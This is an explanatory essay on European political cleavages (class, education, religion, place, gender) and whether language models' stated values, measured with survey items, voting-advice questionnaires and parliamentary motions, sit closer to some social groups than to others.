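# Do the value skews of language models follow political cleavages in European societies?

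## What cleavages are and what it means for a model's values to be skewed

When large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions about subjects such as income inequality, gay rights and climate change, their answers agree with some people's views more than with others'. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey (ESS), a cross-national survey that has run since 2002, and found that agreement differed by education, income, occupation and religion. Several of these characteristics have divided European electorates for generations. Political scientists call a lasting political divide a cleavage when it is rooted in social groups, with shared values or an identity on each side and parties that represent them. Whether the models' pattern of agreement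 follows Europe's cleavages is a separate question.

A model can stand to the left of the average voter and still be equally far from workers and managers, or from Catholics and people without a religion, because the members of each group disagree among themselves. Social position has long been a poor guide to an individual's politics. *Cleavage theory meets Europe's crises* (Hooghe and Marks, 2017) notes that even in the 1950s and 1960s, when class voting was supposedly at its height, about a third of Britain's manual workers backed the Conservatives or the Liberals. It also cites figures that Richard Rose published in 1974 for fifteen democracies. In the median country, occupation accounted for 4.9 per cent of the variation in party choice, and religion for 8.0 per cent. Education, occupation, place of residence, sex and age together account for about 10 per cent of the variation in voting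 for today's green and radical right parties. Group averages can still differ when these percentages are small. But a model whose answers resemble a green voter's may not resemble a typical graduate's, so the model has to be compared with the groups themselves.

### From social conflict to cleavage

Modern work on cleavages starts from Lipset and Rokkan's 1967 essay *Cleavage Structures, Party Systems, and Voter Alignments*, which traced the party systems of Western Europe to four conflicts that grew out of two upheavals.

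The first upheaval, which they called the National Revolution, was the building of centralised states. It set the culture of the capital against linguistic, ethnic and religious minorities in the provinces (centre–periphery), and the state against the privileges of the Church (state–church). The conflict with the Church covered marriage, divorce and funerals, but the fundamental issue was control of the schools. The Industrial Revolution then added conflicts between landed interests and rising industrialists (urban–rural) and between owners and workers (employers–workers, or the class cleavage).

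Where these conflicts were strong, they shaped much of people's daily lives. Lipset and Rokkan describe Dutch society as divided for close to a century into separate Catholic, orthodox Protestant and secular columns. Church movements of this kind ran their own schools, trade unions, sports clubs and newspapers, which kept members loyal and isolated them from rival ideas. Only the class conflict produced parties everywhere. The conflict between town and country, for example, led farmers in the Nordic countries to found agrarian parties, but it seldom produced a party in France, Italy or Spain.

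*Lipset and Rokkan meet data* (Emanuele and Marino, 2025) points out that the essay never properly defined "cleavage", its central term. Stefano Bartolini and Peter Mair supplied a definition in 1990, and most later work either uses or disputes it. On their account, a cleavage has three elements: a social basis, meaning a conflict that sorts people into distinct groups; values and beliefs that people on the same side share and that give them a sense of identity; and an organisation, such as a party, union, church or movement, that turns the group into a political force.

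The conflict between town and country shows how a real difference between groups can fall short of a full cleavage. Crulli and Emanuele (2025), in *Bringing Rokkan into the twenty-first century*, surveyed 10,701 people in seven Western European countries and checked eight conflicts for all three elements. Fifty-nine per cent of respondents placed themselves on the rural side. Country dwellers made up 30.5 per cent of that side, 7.3 percentage points more than in the sample as a whole, so the conflict has a social basis. It also has an identity, since 69 per cent of the rural side felt close to others who took that side, and a majority of them thought the conflict important. But when asked which party could credibly represent their group, both rural and urban sympathisers most often answered that no party could, so Crulli and Emanuele do not count the conflict as a full cleavage. The conflict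 between workers and employers clearly had all three elements. Seventy-four per cent of the workers' side identified with it, and they named the social democrats as their most credible representatives.

These verdicts depend on cut-offs that Crulli and Emanuele chose, such as requiring a majority on at least one side to identify with that side. Pooling seven countries may also hide a country where rural voters do have a party that represents them. Still, the case illustrates how villagers and city people can disagree, know that they disagree and care about it without the disagreement doing much to organise party politics.

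Hooghe and Marks (2024), in *How Does the Education Cleavage Stack Up Against the Classic Cleavages*, argue that requiring all three elements ties the definition too closely to the old parties. Unions and congregations existed long before the socialist and Christian democratic parties that drew on them, and no party founded since the 1980s could build on anything similar. Hooghe and Marks would require only a durable tie between a social group and a party. They measure this tie with a Party Cleavage Index, which is the group's share of a party's voters minus its share of the whole electorate. Bornschier, Haffert and colleagues, in *Cleavage Formation in the Twenty-First Century*, also think that new cleavages have formed, but they give group identity a much larger role because they see it as connecting a person's place in society with their choice of party.

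This dispute matters when comparing language models with people, because a model belongs to no social class and casts no vote. Its answers can resemble only the values on one side of a divide, which are the second of Bartolini and Mair's elements. Evidence about the groups and the parties has to come from research on people.

That research also has to be recent. Marks et al. (2021) write that old divides can weaken as the institutions behind them shape each generation less than the one before, and that a new cleavage may then form on top of them. The original four cleavages may not have been stable either. Lipset and Rokkan thought that the party systems of the 1960s still reflected the cleavages of the 1920s, but when Emanuele and Marino tested this with election data from seventeen countries, the evidence was inconclusive. The 1967 list is therefore only a starting point for predictions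 about today's voters.

### Two political dimensions

A cleavage separates groups of people, while a dimension is a line along which opinions or party programmes vary, regardless of who holds them. According to *The European Ideological Space in Voters' Own Words*, there is broad agreement that politics in Western democracies has two dimensions, one economic and one cultural.

The economic dimension is the left–right divide over redistribution, taxes and the role of the state. One ESS question on this dimension is whether the government should reduce differences in income levels. The cultural dimension is often called GAL–TAN because it runs from green, alternative and libertarian to traditionalist, authoritarian and nationalist. An ESS question on this dimension is whether gay and lesbian couples should have the same rights to adopt children as straight couples.

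Many parties are on the left of one dimension and the right of the other, so a single left-right scale, though simpler and common in everyday politics, describes them poorly. *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe* (Rovny, Polk and colleagues, 2025) asked 609 political scientists to judge the positions of 279 parties. It describes Germany's Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht, which split from an established left party, as far left with far-right positions on culture. The radical right parties are all towards the TAN end, but their economic positions vary. France's Rassemblement National is vaguely centre-left, while Vox in Spain and the Alternative für Deutschland are clearly on the right. Across all the parties in 2024, the correlation between economic position and support for European integration was effectively zero, while the correlation between positions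 on integration and immigration, two issues close to the cultural dimension, was 0.53.

Voters also seem to keep the dimensions separate. Crulli and Emanuele treat the conflicts over immigration, LGBTQ+ rights and the environment as parts of one GAL–TAN cleavage because, in their survey, all three drew on similar social groups and parties. The class cleavage remained separate. Other researchers define the cultural divide a little differently. Bornschier and colleagues call it universalism against particularism, while Hooghe and Marks call it a transnational cleavage because they put immigration and European integration at its core.

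"Left-leaning" is therefore an incomplete description of a language model. A model might favour both redistribution and adoption by same-sex couples, or only one of them, and which groups' values are closest to its own would depend on that combination.

### In what sense a model has values

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. The training procedure compares each prediction with the actual text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make later predictions slightly better. After enough training, the model can plausibly continue almost any passage, including one that ends with a survey question. At this stage it can write in many voices, because the text it learned from contained many.

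Post-training narrows that range. People, or automated systems standing in for them, rate different answers to the same request, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Wightman and colleagues, citing earlier work, name reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known version of this process, as one of the mechanisms behind bias in language models. When a finished model agrees that same-sex couples should be able to adopt, its answer therefore reflects both what people wrote and what the raters preferred. The developers may or may not have decided on that particular answer.

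None of this requires the model to hold a conviction. A survey respondent's answers are connected, at least loosely, to a life outside the interview. With a model, researchers have only the answer, which is a number on a scale or a sentence they can convert into one. This is why Wightman and colleagues write of *stated* values. They grant that multiple-choice answers are an imperfect stand-in for values in any case, and that critics consider them a poor sample of how models behave in ordinary use. A model that picks "agree strongly" in a questionnaire might list many considerations on both sides when a user raises the same topic in conversation. Some models also answer the same question differently on repeated attempts, or decline to answer.

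The word "values" is imprecise even when applied to people. The European Social Survey (ESS) aims to measure abstract values by briefly describing imaginary people and asking respondents how similar they are to each one. It also asks for opinions on concrete issues. Two people can give the same answers about the portraits but disagree about policy. Answers to both kinds of question count as values here, though results can depend on which kind a researcher uses.

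A model has a value skew when its stated values are systematically closer to some groups' answers than to others'. An invented example shows how this differs from a political lean. On a five-point scale where 1 means "agree strongly", a model answers 1 to both the income question and the adoption question. On income, half of graduates answer 2 and half answer 3, and people without a degree split the same way. The model is to the left of both groups and an average of 1.5 points from each, so it has a lean but no skew by education. On adoption, graduates split evenly between 1 and 2, and people without a degree split evenly between 3 and 4. The model is an average of 0.5 points from graduates and 2.5 points from people without a degree, so it is heavily skewed towards graduates.

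A skew can also arise without a lean. If everyone in one group answers 3 and the members of another split evenly between 1 and 5, both groups average 3. A centrist model that answers 3 agrees with everyone in the first group but is two points away from everyone in the second.

A group is *under-represented* if its answers are further from a model's than the population's are on average. Even a majority, such as the roughly two in three of Crulli and Emanuele's respondents who had no degree, can be under-represented in this sense. Distance from a model doesn't show that either the group or the model is wrong. One of the questions that Wightman and colleagues selected asks whether climate change comes from natural processes or human activity, and a gap between a model and a group on that question may reflect differences in knowledge as much as in values.

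### How to test for a match

Wightman and colleagues compared respondents by country and by fifteen social characteristics. With that many comparisons, some difference is bound to look like a cleavage to a reader who already has cleavages in mind. To guard against this, we work out what cleavage research implies before turning to the results.

1. Identify the groups. Research on voters shows which groups stand on opposite sides of Europe's present divides, and which parties they support.
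2. Locate the models on the economic dimension and on GAL–TAN, separately.
3. Derive predictions by putting the first two steps together. If models sit near the GAL end and one group does too, its members should agree with the models more than average. If the groups on either side of a divide hold much the same views on a dimension, the prediction is that they will not differ, and a large gap would count against it.
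4. Measure agreement by comparing each person's survey answers with a model's answers to the same questions, then averaging within groups.
5. Read the result for each divide by itself. A match on education is no evidence of a match on religion or place of residence, and a difference between countries can look like a difference between groups when a group is concentrated in a few of them.
6. Estimate the political effects. This step needs evidence of another kind, about who uses the models, for what, and whether the answers change anyone's opinion or vote. A group can be far from a model on every question in the survey and lose nothing by it if its members never ask the model about politics.

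## Which groups European cleavage research sets apart

Some researchers look for cleavages among today's voters by examining which groups each party's votes come from. Others examine which side of a conflict individuals take and whether they feel they belong there. Both approaches reveal a cultural divide related to education but lead to different conclusions about class.

### Whose votes the parties win

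The Party Cleavage Index starts from the party. With C for a group's share of the party's voters and S for its share of the whole electorate, Hooghe and Marks write it as:

Party Cleavage Index = C − S

C depends on the size of the group (S), on the proportion of the group that votes for the party (A) and on the party's share of the whole vote (V):

C = S × A ÷ V

In their worked example, workers are 60 per cent of voters, 40 per cent of workers vote for a socialist party, and the party wins 30 per cent of the vote. Workers who back the party are therefore 24 per cent of all voters (0.6 × 0.4) and 80 per cent of the party's supporters (24 ÷ 30). That is 20 percentage points more than workers' 60 per cent share of the electorate, so the index is 20.

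Most workers in this example vote for some other party, but the index can still be high because it measures the make-up of a party's support rather than the loyalty of a group. Hooghe and Marks illustrate this with two more invented parties. The first wins only 10 per cent of the vote, but 8 of those 10 points come from workers, who are half of the electorate. Its index is 30, although just 16 per cent of workers vote for it. The second wins 45 per cent of the vote and the support of more than half of all workers, but its index is only 9.4 because many other people vote for it too. An older measure, the Alford index, compares the percentage of workers who vote for the left with the percentage of non-workers who do. It ranks the second party as more class-based because it does not adjust for a party's size.

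Hooghe and Marks applied their index to surveys of 523,065 eligible voters in Belgium, Britain, Denmark, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and the Netherlands. They classed green, new left and social-liberal parties as GAL, and radical nationalist parties as TAN. In 1975 the index for people with higher education was 12.1 in the GAL parties and 2.0 in the TAN parties, a gap of 10.1 points. By 2020 the figures were 20.5 and −20.5, a gap of 41.0 points. The measure of higher education was based on staying in full-time education until age 20 in surveys before 2002, and on qualifications in later ones. This change may distort the trend around the turn of the century, but it could hardly explain a fourfold increase in the gap.

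Other characteristics separated the two kinds of party less sharply. In 2020, production workers were more common among TAN voters by 18.5 points, and women were more common among GAL voters by 14.2 points.

Meanwhile the old class divide between the mainstream parties almost disappeared. In 1975 the index for workers was 10.9 points higher in the parties of the traditional left than in those of the traditional right. By 2020 the difference was 2.9 points, and workers made up a slightly smaller share of the left's voters than of the electorate. By the early 1990s, TAN parties already relied more on workers than the left did. Workers also made up a growing share of nonvoters.

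Hooghe and Marks used some of the first election surveys to judge whether an index of around 20 is large. The index for workers was 27.4 in Germany's Social Democratic Party in 1957, 18.5 in the Norwegian Labour Party in the same year and 21.5 in the British Labour Party in 1964. In six countries between 2016 and 2020, it was 22.2 for the highly educated in GAL parties and 18.7 for the less educated in TAN parties. By this measure, today's GAL and TAN parties have about as distinct a social base as the Norwegian and British Labour parties had then.

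GAL and TAN parties, however, win much smaller shares of their groups than Labour once won of the working class. In 1964, 65 per cent of British workers voted Labour. In the six recent surveys, 22 per cent of highly educated people voted for a GAL party, and the published figures imply that about 9 per cent of everyone else did. About 11 per cent of less educated people voted for a TAN party, against roughly 5 per cent of the highly educated. All these percentages include non-voters. Most people on both sides of the education divide therefore vote for neither kind of party. The index is good evidence about who green and radical right voters are, but weaker evidence about what a typical graduate thinks.

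### Why education, and what kind

Hooghe and Marks explain the divide by what they call an information revolution. From the 1960s, economic growth came to depend more on knowledge, and governments expanded higher education to supply it. Many of the new graduates, women especially, went into professions that deal with people and culture. They had little in common with the industrial workers around whom the centre-left had organised, and cared more about the environment, women's rights and minorities. GAL parties grew out of this group from the 1980s. From the 1990s, semi-skilled workers lost jobs and social standing because of automation, trade and the movement of factories abroad, and TAN parties won many of them over.

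Class once divided people durably because few could leave the class they were born into. On this account, education has a similar effect because most people decide in their teens whether to get a degree and find it hard to change course later. That decision then affects their work, income and choice of friends. Universities also bring together large numbers of people with similar prospects, as factories once did.

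Marks, Attewell and colleagues (2019), in *A Cleavage Perspective on European Party Competition*, describe education as more a marker of people's politics than a cause. They cite studies that followed the same people over time and found that further education had little effect on their political affinities. A degree also partly reflects a person's parents and upbringing, and those may explain much of the political difference between people with and without degrees.

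Hooghe and Marks (2022) argue in *The social roots of the transnational cleavage* that people's field of study influences green and TAN voting more than their level of education. Comparing graduates with everyone else groups social workers with engineers, so it probably understates how far some graduates are from the rest of the population.

### Why income pulls the other way

*Brahmin Left Versus Merchant Right* (Gethin, Martínez-Toledano and Piketty, 2021) combines surveys from more than 300 elections in 21 Western democracies. In the 1950s and 1960s the left, in which the paper includes the greens, did best among people with low incomes and among people with little education. By the 2010s highly educated people had moved to the left, while people with high incomes still voted for the right, even though people with more education usually earn more. The title compares these two elites to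 the Indian castes of priests and merchants.

A modestly paid teacher and a well-off builder who left school at sixteen would be the clearest cases on each side. A well-paid lawyer has reasons to vote for either.

Gethin and colleagues looked for an explanation in the parties' manifestos, which they placed on an economic and a sociocultural axis. The parties with the most pro-market programmes drew extra support from high-income voters in the 1960s and still do. The correlation between a party's cultural position and its voters' education rose from zero in the 1960s to nearly 0.5 in the 2010s. Portugal and Ireland, where parties differ least on cultural questions, are also the two countries where educated voters had not yet moved to the left.

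Manifestos can't establish that the parties' new emphasis on culture caused the split among voters, because they record what parties stress and not what they do in office. Gethin and colleagues acknowledge that poorer voters may instead have stopped believing that the left would redistribute income, or come to see the left as the defender of people who do well in education.

They also find that green and anti-immigration parties account for only about 15 per cent of the reversal. This is compatible with Hooghe and Marks's finding that education divides those parties far more than the mainstream ones, because the reversal is a change over time, while Hooghe and Marks's index describes parties' current voters. A social democratic party whose voters were once much less educated than average, and are now about average, has contributed a great deal to the reversal, but its index today is close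 to zero.

### Which side people say they are on

Crulli and Emanuele started from individuals, whom they surveyed online between March and May 2024 in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The survey described eight conflicts. For each one, respondents placed themselves on one of the two sides, rated how important the conflict was to them and how close they felt to others on their side, and named the party they thought could most credibly represent that side.

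To count as a cleavage, a conflict had to pass several tests. On at least one side, more than half of the people had to rate the conflict's importance above the midpoint, and more than half had to rate their closeness to that side above the midpoint. The social group that earlier research associates with the conflict had to be more common on its expected side than in the whole sample. Finally, people on at least one side had to name one party family more often than they answered "no party is credible".

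The table gives the results for the side that Crulli and Emanuele think wants to change the status quo. In every conflict, this side cared more than its opponents.

| Conflict (side shown) | Respondents on this side | Of these, identify with it | Expected group, and its excess on this side | Most credible party family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers–workers (workers) | 74% | 74% | Production workers, +0.4 points | Social democratic |
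| Economy–environment (environment) | 59% | 68% | Graduates, +1.9 | Green |
| Ethnonationalists–cosmopolitans (cosmopolitans) | 57% | 62% | Graduates, +3.1 | Social democratic |
| Traditional family–LGBTQ+ rights (LGBTQ+ rights) | 50% | 60% | Graduates, +2.3 | Social democratic |
| Skilled–unskilled workers (unskilled) | 44% | 60% | Non-graduates, +5.5 | Social democratic |
| Centre–periphery (periphery) | 42% | 53% | Ethnic minorities, +3.2 | Social democratic |
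| Urban–rural (rural) | 59% | 69% | Country dwellers, +7.3 | None |
| State–church (church) | 37.5% | 57% | Weekly churchgoers, +6.1 | None |

Class was the conflict that mattered most to people and formed identities most strongly, closely followed by the environment. Six of the eight conflicts passed every test, and the other two, state–church and urban–rural, failed only the last one.

Three of the six are the cultural conflicts that make up the GAL–TAN cleavage. On the TAN side, nationalists and defenders of the traditional family both see the radical right as the most credible party family. Groups on the GAL side differ in which party family they trust. Once the researchers allowed for people's backgrounds and general left–right position, environmentalists leaned especially towards the greens, supporters of LGBTQ+ rights towards the radical left and cosmopolitans towards the social democrats.

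One study finds that class has almost vanished from party politics, and the other that it is the strongest divide of all. Much of this disagreement comes from how they define "worker". Hooghe and Marks treat it as an occupation, while Crulli and Emanuele treat it as a side that anyone can take, and three quarters of their respondents took it. Production workers made up 9.9 per cent of that side, barely more than their share of the sample, so they must have made up roughly 8 per cent of the employers' side. Sympathy with workers is widespread and strongly felt, but factory workers are hardly more likely to feel it than anyone else. Other characteristics separated the sides more clearly. Among respondents who felt strongly about the conflict, managers leaned towards the employers, as did, to a lesser extent, men and people who were rich, educated or religious.

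Group size explains most of the contrast over education. Compared with the sample as a whole, the share of graduates is 3.1 points higher among cosmopolitans, while the share of highly educated people is about 20 points higher in GAL parties. Cosmopolitans make up 57 per cent of the population, so they can't differ much from it on average. A party with 15 per cent of the vote can differ more, and it probably attracts the people who care most about its issues.

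The studies are therefore compatible. Class still divides opinion on economic conflict, though it does little to separate mainstream left voters from mainstream right voters. On cultural questions, opinion differs only moderately between graduates and others, but the parties at the two extremes have very different voters.

### How a social position becomes an identity

Bornschier and colleagues wanted to know how people whom researchers classify as "routine manual workers" or "sociocultural professionals" come to vote alike, even though no party today campaigns for them under those names. In the 1950s, a party could appeal to "the working class" or to "Catholics" and expect those people to recognise themselves.

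They argue that social position affects whom people feel close to, and that parties then appeal to those feelings. In the winter of 2020–2021 they surveyed about 10,000 people in France, Germany, Switzerland and England. Respondents rated how close they felt to seventeen groups, including people with a degree, rural people, feminists, people who do hard and tiring work, and people with Christian-Western values. Four groups best separated the two ends of the cultural divide: cosmopolitans, people from immigrant families, people of one's own nationality, and people described as "down-to-earth and rooted to home".

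None of the four groups is an occupation or a level of education, but education, class and place of residence all influence who feels close to them. Bornschier and colleagues explain this with the idea from social psychology that people want to think well of the groups they belong to. Someone whose job has lost pay or prestige gains little from identifying with "the less educated", but can take pride in a nation, a village or a reputation for hard work. Economic loss can therefore lead to cultural loyalties, and to a vote for a party on the particularist side of the divide, which promises to protect the national community and its traditions. The universalist side favours equal rights and recognition regardless of origin, gender or way of life, and its supporters are more often highly educated.

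These loyalties seem to be to broad blocks of parties more than to any single party. In each of the four countries, 65 to 74 per cent of respondents would consider voting only for parties in a single block, such as the new left or the far right. A voter who moves from the social democrats to the greens stays on the same side of the cleavage.

### Generation and gender

Young people may vote differently from old people because of their age, in which case they will change as they grow older. They may also differ because of their cohort, or when they grew up, in which case the difference will last. Gethin and colleagues found that the young lean left by about as much as they did in the 1950s. This rules out a new conflict between generations, at least on a simple left–right count, but it doesn't show whether age or cohort is the cause, because the gap would stay constant if people moved right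 as they aged or if each generation started out further left than the one before.

The evidence for a cohort effect is stronger for education. Older people with little schooling still tend to vote for the left, as their class traditionally did, while the left's gains among the highly educated are concentrated among the young. Marks and colleagues found a similar pattern in European Social Survey data on 147,671 voters in 24 countries between 2002 and 2016. Education, occupation, gender and place of residence all separated green from TAN voters more sharply among people born after 1970 than among those born before 1950. Generation seems to matter less as a divide of its own than because the other divides are stronger in younger generations.

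Gender is the only characteristic besides education for which Gethin and colleagues found a clear reversal. Women used to vote more conservatively than men in nearly all the countries, and now they vote further to the left. Hooghe and Marks studied the parties at the two ends of the cultural divide, GAL and TAN. They found that women's over-representation in GAL parties has grown since 1975, but their share of TAN voters has also risen, and the overall gap has narrowed from 18.8 to 14.2 points.

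Among younger people, gender and education reinforce each other. GAL parties have especially strong support among young, highly educated women, and Hooghe and Marks put less educated men in production jobs at the opposite pole. These findings don't describe the newest voters well, because the youngest cohort of Marks and colleagues included everyone from 21 to the mid-forties. A recent split between men and women in their twenties would barely show up in such a broad group.

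### City and countryside

Across the 24 countries, Green parties had the most urban electorate of any party family, and TAN parties had the second most rural, after the Christian democrats. These figures don't establish that living in a city changes people's views, because cities contain more graduates and professionals, who would probably hold much the same views elsewhere. Researchers call this a compositional effect. In a contextual effect, something about the place itself, such as daily contact with immigrants, influences people's opinions.

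Some evidence supports an effect of place beyond composition. Marks and colleagues cite a nine-country study that found people from the same social groups behaving very differently in metropolitan areas with distinct interests and lifestyles. When Crulli and Emanuele held education, occupation, age, income, religion and other characteristics constant, country dwellers were still more likely to take the TAN side on immigration, LGBTQ+ rights and the environment. This doesn't prove that living in the countryside shaped their views. People who like diversity may move to the city, while those who don't may stay in the countryside or leave the city, and a single survey can't distinguish this sorting from the influence of place.

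Rural areas have favoured conservative parties since the 1950s, but Gethin and colleagues found that in most countries the urban-rural gap has stayed the same or shrunk. Place is therefore a real but secondary divide, and a raw comparison of city and country will exaggerate it by including the effect of education.

### Religion and ethnic minorities

Religious people in Crulli and Emanuele's survey, Catholics in particular, tended towards the TAN side of all three cultural conflicts. Yet radical right (TAN) voters are about as secular as Europeans in general. In the 24-country data, the share of people who rarely or never attend services was only 1.6 points lower among TAN voters than in the electorate as a whole. It was 14.0 points higher among green voters and 13.1 points higher among radical left voters.

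Religion still mainly distinguishes people who vote for Christian democratic parties. Marks and colleagues suggest that attending church regularly keeps people loyal to those parties even when they agree with the radical right about immigration. How religious people vote is therefore a poor guide to their opinions. That loyalty may be fading, since religion distinguishes traditional parties' voters much less among people born after 1970.

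Research on ethnic minorities is harder to summarise because the category combines very different people. A Catalan and the daughter of Turkish immigrants in Germany may both count as minorities, but they have different relations to the state and different parties to choose from. In Crulli and Emanuele's survey, members of ethnic minorities and people of non-Christian religions tended to side with the periphery against the centre and with the church against the state. Supporters of the periphery favour the radical left and regional parties, while those who side with the church favour the Christian democrats, to the extent that they trust any party. Regional parties are the most credible representatives of the periphery in Scotland and in Spain, particularly in Catalonia, Galicia and the Basque Country. Minorities from recent immigration seldom have a party of their own, so any distinct opinions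 they hold may not show up in how they vote.

### Central and Eastern Europe

Almost all of this evidence comes from Western Europe. Crulli and Emanuele chose seven western countries because party systems there had most clearly developed along cleavage lines. In the east, four decades of communist rule interrupted the free parties, unions and church organisations that the older cleavages depended on.

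Even so, there are signs of a similar cultural divide in the east. Marks and colleagues report that their main results, including the large education gap between green and TAN voters, hold there as well as in the north-west and the south. But they left out parties with very few voters in the surveys, so their results show little about the GAL side in countries without a sizeable green party.

Bornschier and colleagues expect the resemblance to be partly superficial. Parties in East-Central Europe compete on broadly similar dimensions, they write, but the social roots are probably different because these societies changed in different ways. Immigration is one example. *Different aspects of the transnational cleavage*, by Teperoglou, Puleo and Carteny, cites research by Swen Hutter and Hanspeter Kriesi which found that political conflict had kept a more stable structure in poorer countries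 with fewer immigrants, many of them in Central and Eastern Europe, even where the parties changed. Where few immigrants have arrived, opposition to immigration is less likely to come from competition for jobs and housing, and the groups most opposed may differ from those in the west.

### The case against a new cleavage

Teperoglou and colleagues doubt that the cultural divide has a strong enough social basis to be a cleavage anywhere in Europe. They used manifestos to sort parties into "integrationist" ones, which favour openness to trade, migration and the European Union, and "demarcationist" ones, which want to restore national boundaries. They used surveys of European elections from 1989 to 2014 and of national elections from 1996 to 2021 to test whether social background predicted which type of party people voted for.

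Social background had little influence. In national elections, blue-collar workers, the unemployed and people with little education were more likely to vote for demarcationist parties, but a blue-collar job, the strongest of these characteristics, raised the predicted probability only from about 6 to 11 per cent. Living in a rural area made no clear difference in national elections and was associated with *less* support for such parties in European ones. The influence of social background also did not grow over the period, as it should have if a cleavage were forming. Teperoglou and colleagues prefer to call the conflict a "divide" rather than a cleavage.

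Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of parties. The classification adds up parties' positions on trade, culture and the EU, so a protectionist left-wing party could be grouped with a radical right party that has quite different voters. Crulli and Emanuele's survey suggests this matters, because people's views on cultural globalisation did not match their views on economic globalisation.

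The two studies differ more in their conclusions than in their numbers. An increase from 6 to 11 per cent is similar to the gap in Hooghe and Marks's six countries, where 5 per cent of highly educated people and 11 per cent of less educated people voted for TAN parties. Teperoglou and colleagues call the five-point increase marginal, whereas Hooghe and Marks consider TAN voters socially distinctive because the parties are about twice as popular among less educated people as among highly educated people.

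Accounts of the trend also conflict less than the competing labels suggest. Hooghe and Marks attribute most of the growth in the GAL parties' index to the expansion of higher education. The share of highly educated people who voted for these parties rose only from 19.8 to 22.3 per cent between the early 1990s and the late 2010s.

It is an open question whether the pattern will last. The workers' parties of the 1950s had unions, newspapers and clubs that passed loyalties from parents to children, and Teperoglou and colleagues find nothing comparable around today's demarcationist parties. Hooghe and Marks think that social movements, shared experience at work and networks of friends may partly serve the same purpose, but they present this as a subject for further research.

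## Where models stand on European political dimensions, and why

To predict which of these groups a model's answers will resemble, researchers first need to know where the model stands on the economic dimension and on GAL–TAN. They usually give it statements or proposals on which parties have already taken a position, and compare its answers with the parties' positions. Most of these tests place models left of centre, closest to green and social democratic parties and furthest from the radical right. It is much less certain how far left models are, because the result changes with the questions and a model that answers inconsistently can look moderate.

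### Voting-advice questionnaires

A voting-advice questionnaire lists policy statements, records each party's position on them and shows users which parties they agree with most. Germany's version is the Wahl-O-Mat, which the Federal Agency for Civic Education publishes before major elections. Users and parties can agree, disagree or be neutral on each of its 38 statements, such as whether Germany should continue to give Ukraine military aid. In the usual scoring, identical answers count as 1, opposite answers as 0, and a neutral answer paired with agree or disagree as 0.5. The average over all statements is the user's agreement with the party.

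*Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Rettenberger, Reischl and Schutera, 2024) tested five open models on the questionnaire for the 2024 European election. Asked in German, Llama 3 70B agreed 88.2 per cent with the Greens, 78.9 per cent with the left-wing party Die Linke and 21.1 per cent with the radical right AfD. The smaller models' scores varied less between parties, but these models also agreed little with the AfD. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (Dormuth, Franke and colleagues, 2025) used the questionnaire for the 2025 federal election and found that models agreed more than 75 per cent with left-wing parties.

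In *Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Kurtulus and Kruspe (2025) put the 2025 statements to three commercial models 100 times each, in German and in English. They counted only identical answers as agreement, so a neutral answer matched a party only if the party was neutral too. The table gives the percentage of matching answers for two of the models.

| Model and language | Greens | SPD (social democrats) | Die Linke | CDU/CSU (Christian democrats) | AfD |
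|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, English | 58 | 55 | 58 | 26 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, German | 84 | 76 | 66 | 45 | 26 |
| DeepSeek, English | 39 | 42 | 37 | 24 | 11 |
| DeepSeek, German | 63 | 71 | 61 | 50 | 26 |

Both models matched every party more often in German, but the order of the parties hardly changed. The third model was Grok 3 mini, whose developer, xAI, had said it wanted to make Grok less "woke". In English, Grok 3 mini matched the Greens on 66 per cent of statements, the SPD on 63 per cent and the AfD on 11 per cent.

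The Greens, the SPD and Die Linke give many of the same answers, so the gaps between them are small. A questionnaire therefore shows more reliably that a model is far from the AfD than which left-wing party it resembles. A single agreement score also does not show whether a model matches the Greens on taxes or on immigration. Experts choose the few dozen statements, and a different selection might change the result.

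### Do larger models lean further left?

In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) concluded from the 2025 Wahl-O-Mat that larger models lean further left. They turned each open model's agreement scores into an imaginary Bundestag, giving more seats to parties with higher scores. They then numbered the five parties in the chamber's seating order, from −1 for Die Linke to 1 for the AfD, and averaged these numbers over the seats. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) were on average 9 per cent left of centre. Those with 32 billion were 14 per cent left, and the largest, with 70 billion, were 22 per cent left. On the same scale, the real Bundestag was 37 per cent right of centre.

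This score is a crude measure of ideology. The Greens are in the middle of the seating order, so a model that agreed only with the Greens would score as perfectly centrist. A model that answers "neutral" to everything, or answers at random, agrees about equally with all parties and also scores near the centre. Small models may therefore look moderate because they answer less decisively. In the 2024 study, for example, Llama 2 7B answered "neutral" to almost every statement in English, while Llama 3 70B never did.

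In a broader comparison, *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 43 models questions from American surveys. Most leaned left or centre-left, but neither a model's size nor whether it was open strongly predicted its leaning.

### Votes on parliamentary motions

In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) collected 2,701 Dutch motions from 2022–2024, 10,584 Norwegian motions from 2018–2024 and 2,480 Spanish motions from 2016–2025, all of which parties had voted on in parliament. They removed the introductions, which often contain persuasive language, and told each model to vote for or against what remained. On the Spanish motions, the models could also abstain.

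The models agreed most with left-wing and green parties in the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. In the Netherlands these were the Socialist Party (SP), the Party for the Animals, the alliance of GroenLinks and the Labour Party (PvdA), and DENK, which campaigns for people from migrant families. The Dutch parties they agreed with least were the PVV and Forum for Democracy, both radical right. In Norway they agreed least with the Conservatives and the Progress Party, and in Spain with the conservative PP and the radical right Vox.

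None of these models is recent. Chen and colleagues tested eight of them in all three countries: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Falcon 3 7B and DeepSeek 7B. They also tested two language-specific models, NorskGPT for Norway and Aguila 7B for Spain, which showed the same general pattern. Apart from the two GPT models, most are small enough to run on a single graphics card. The smaller models' votes sometimes changed when the researchers reworded the instructions, but the overall order of the parties stayed the same. Mistral 7B gave unusable answers to 15 per cent of the Dutch motions.

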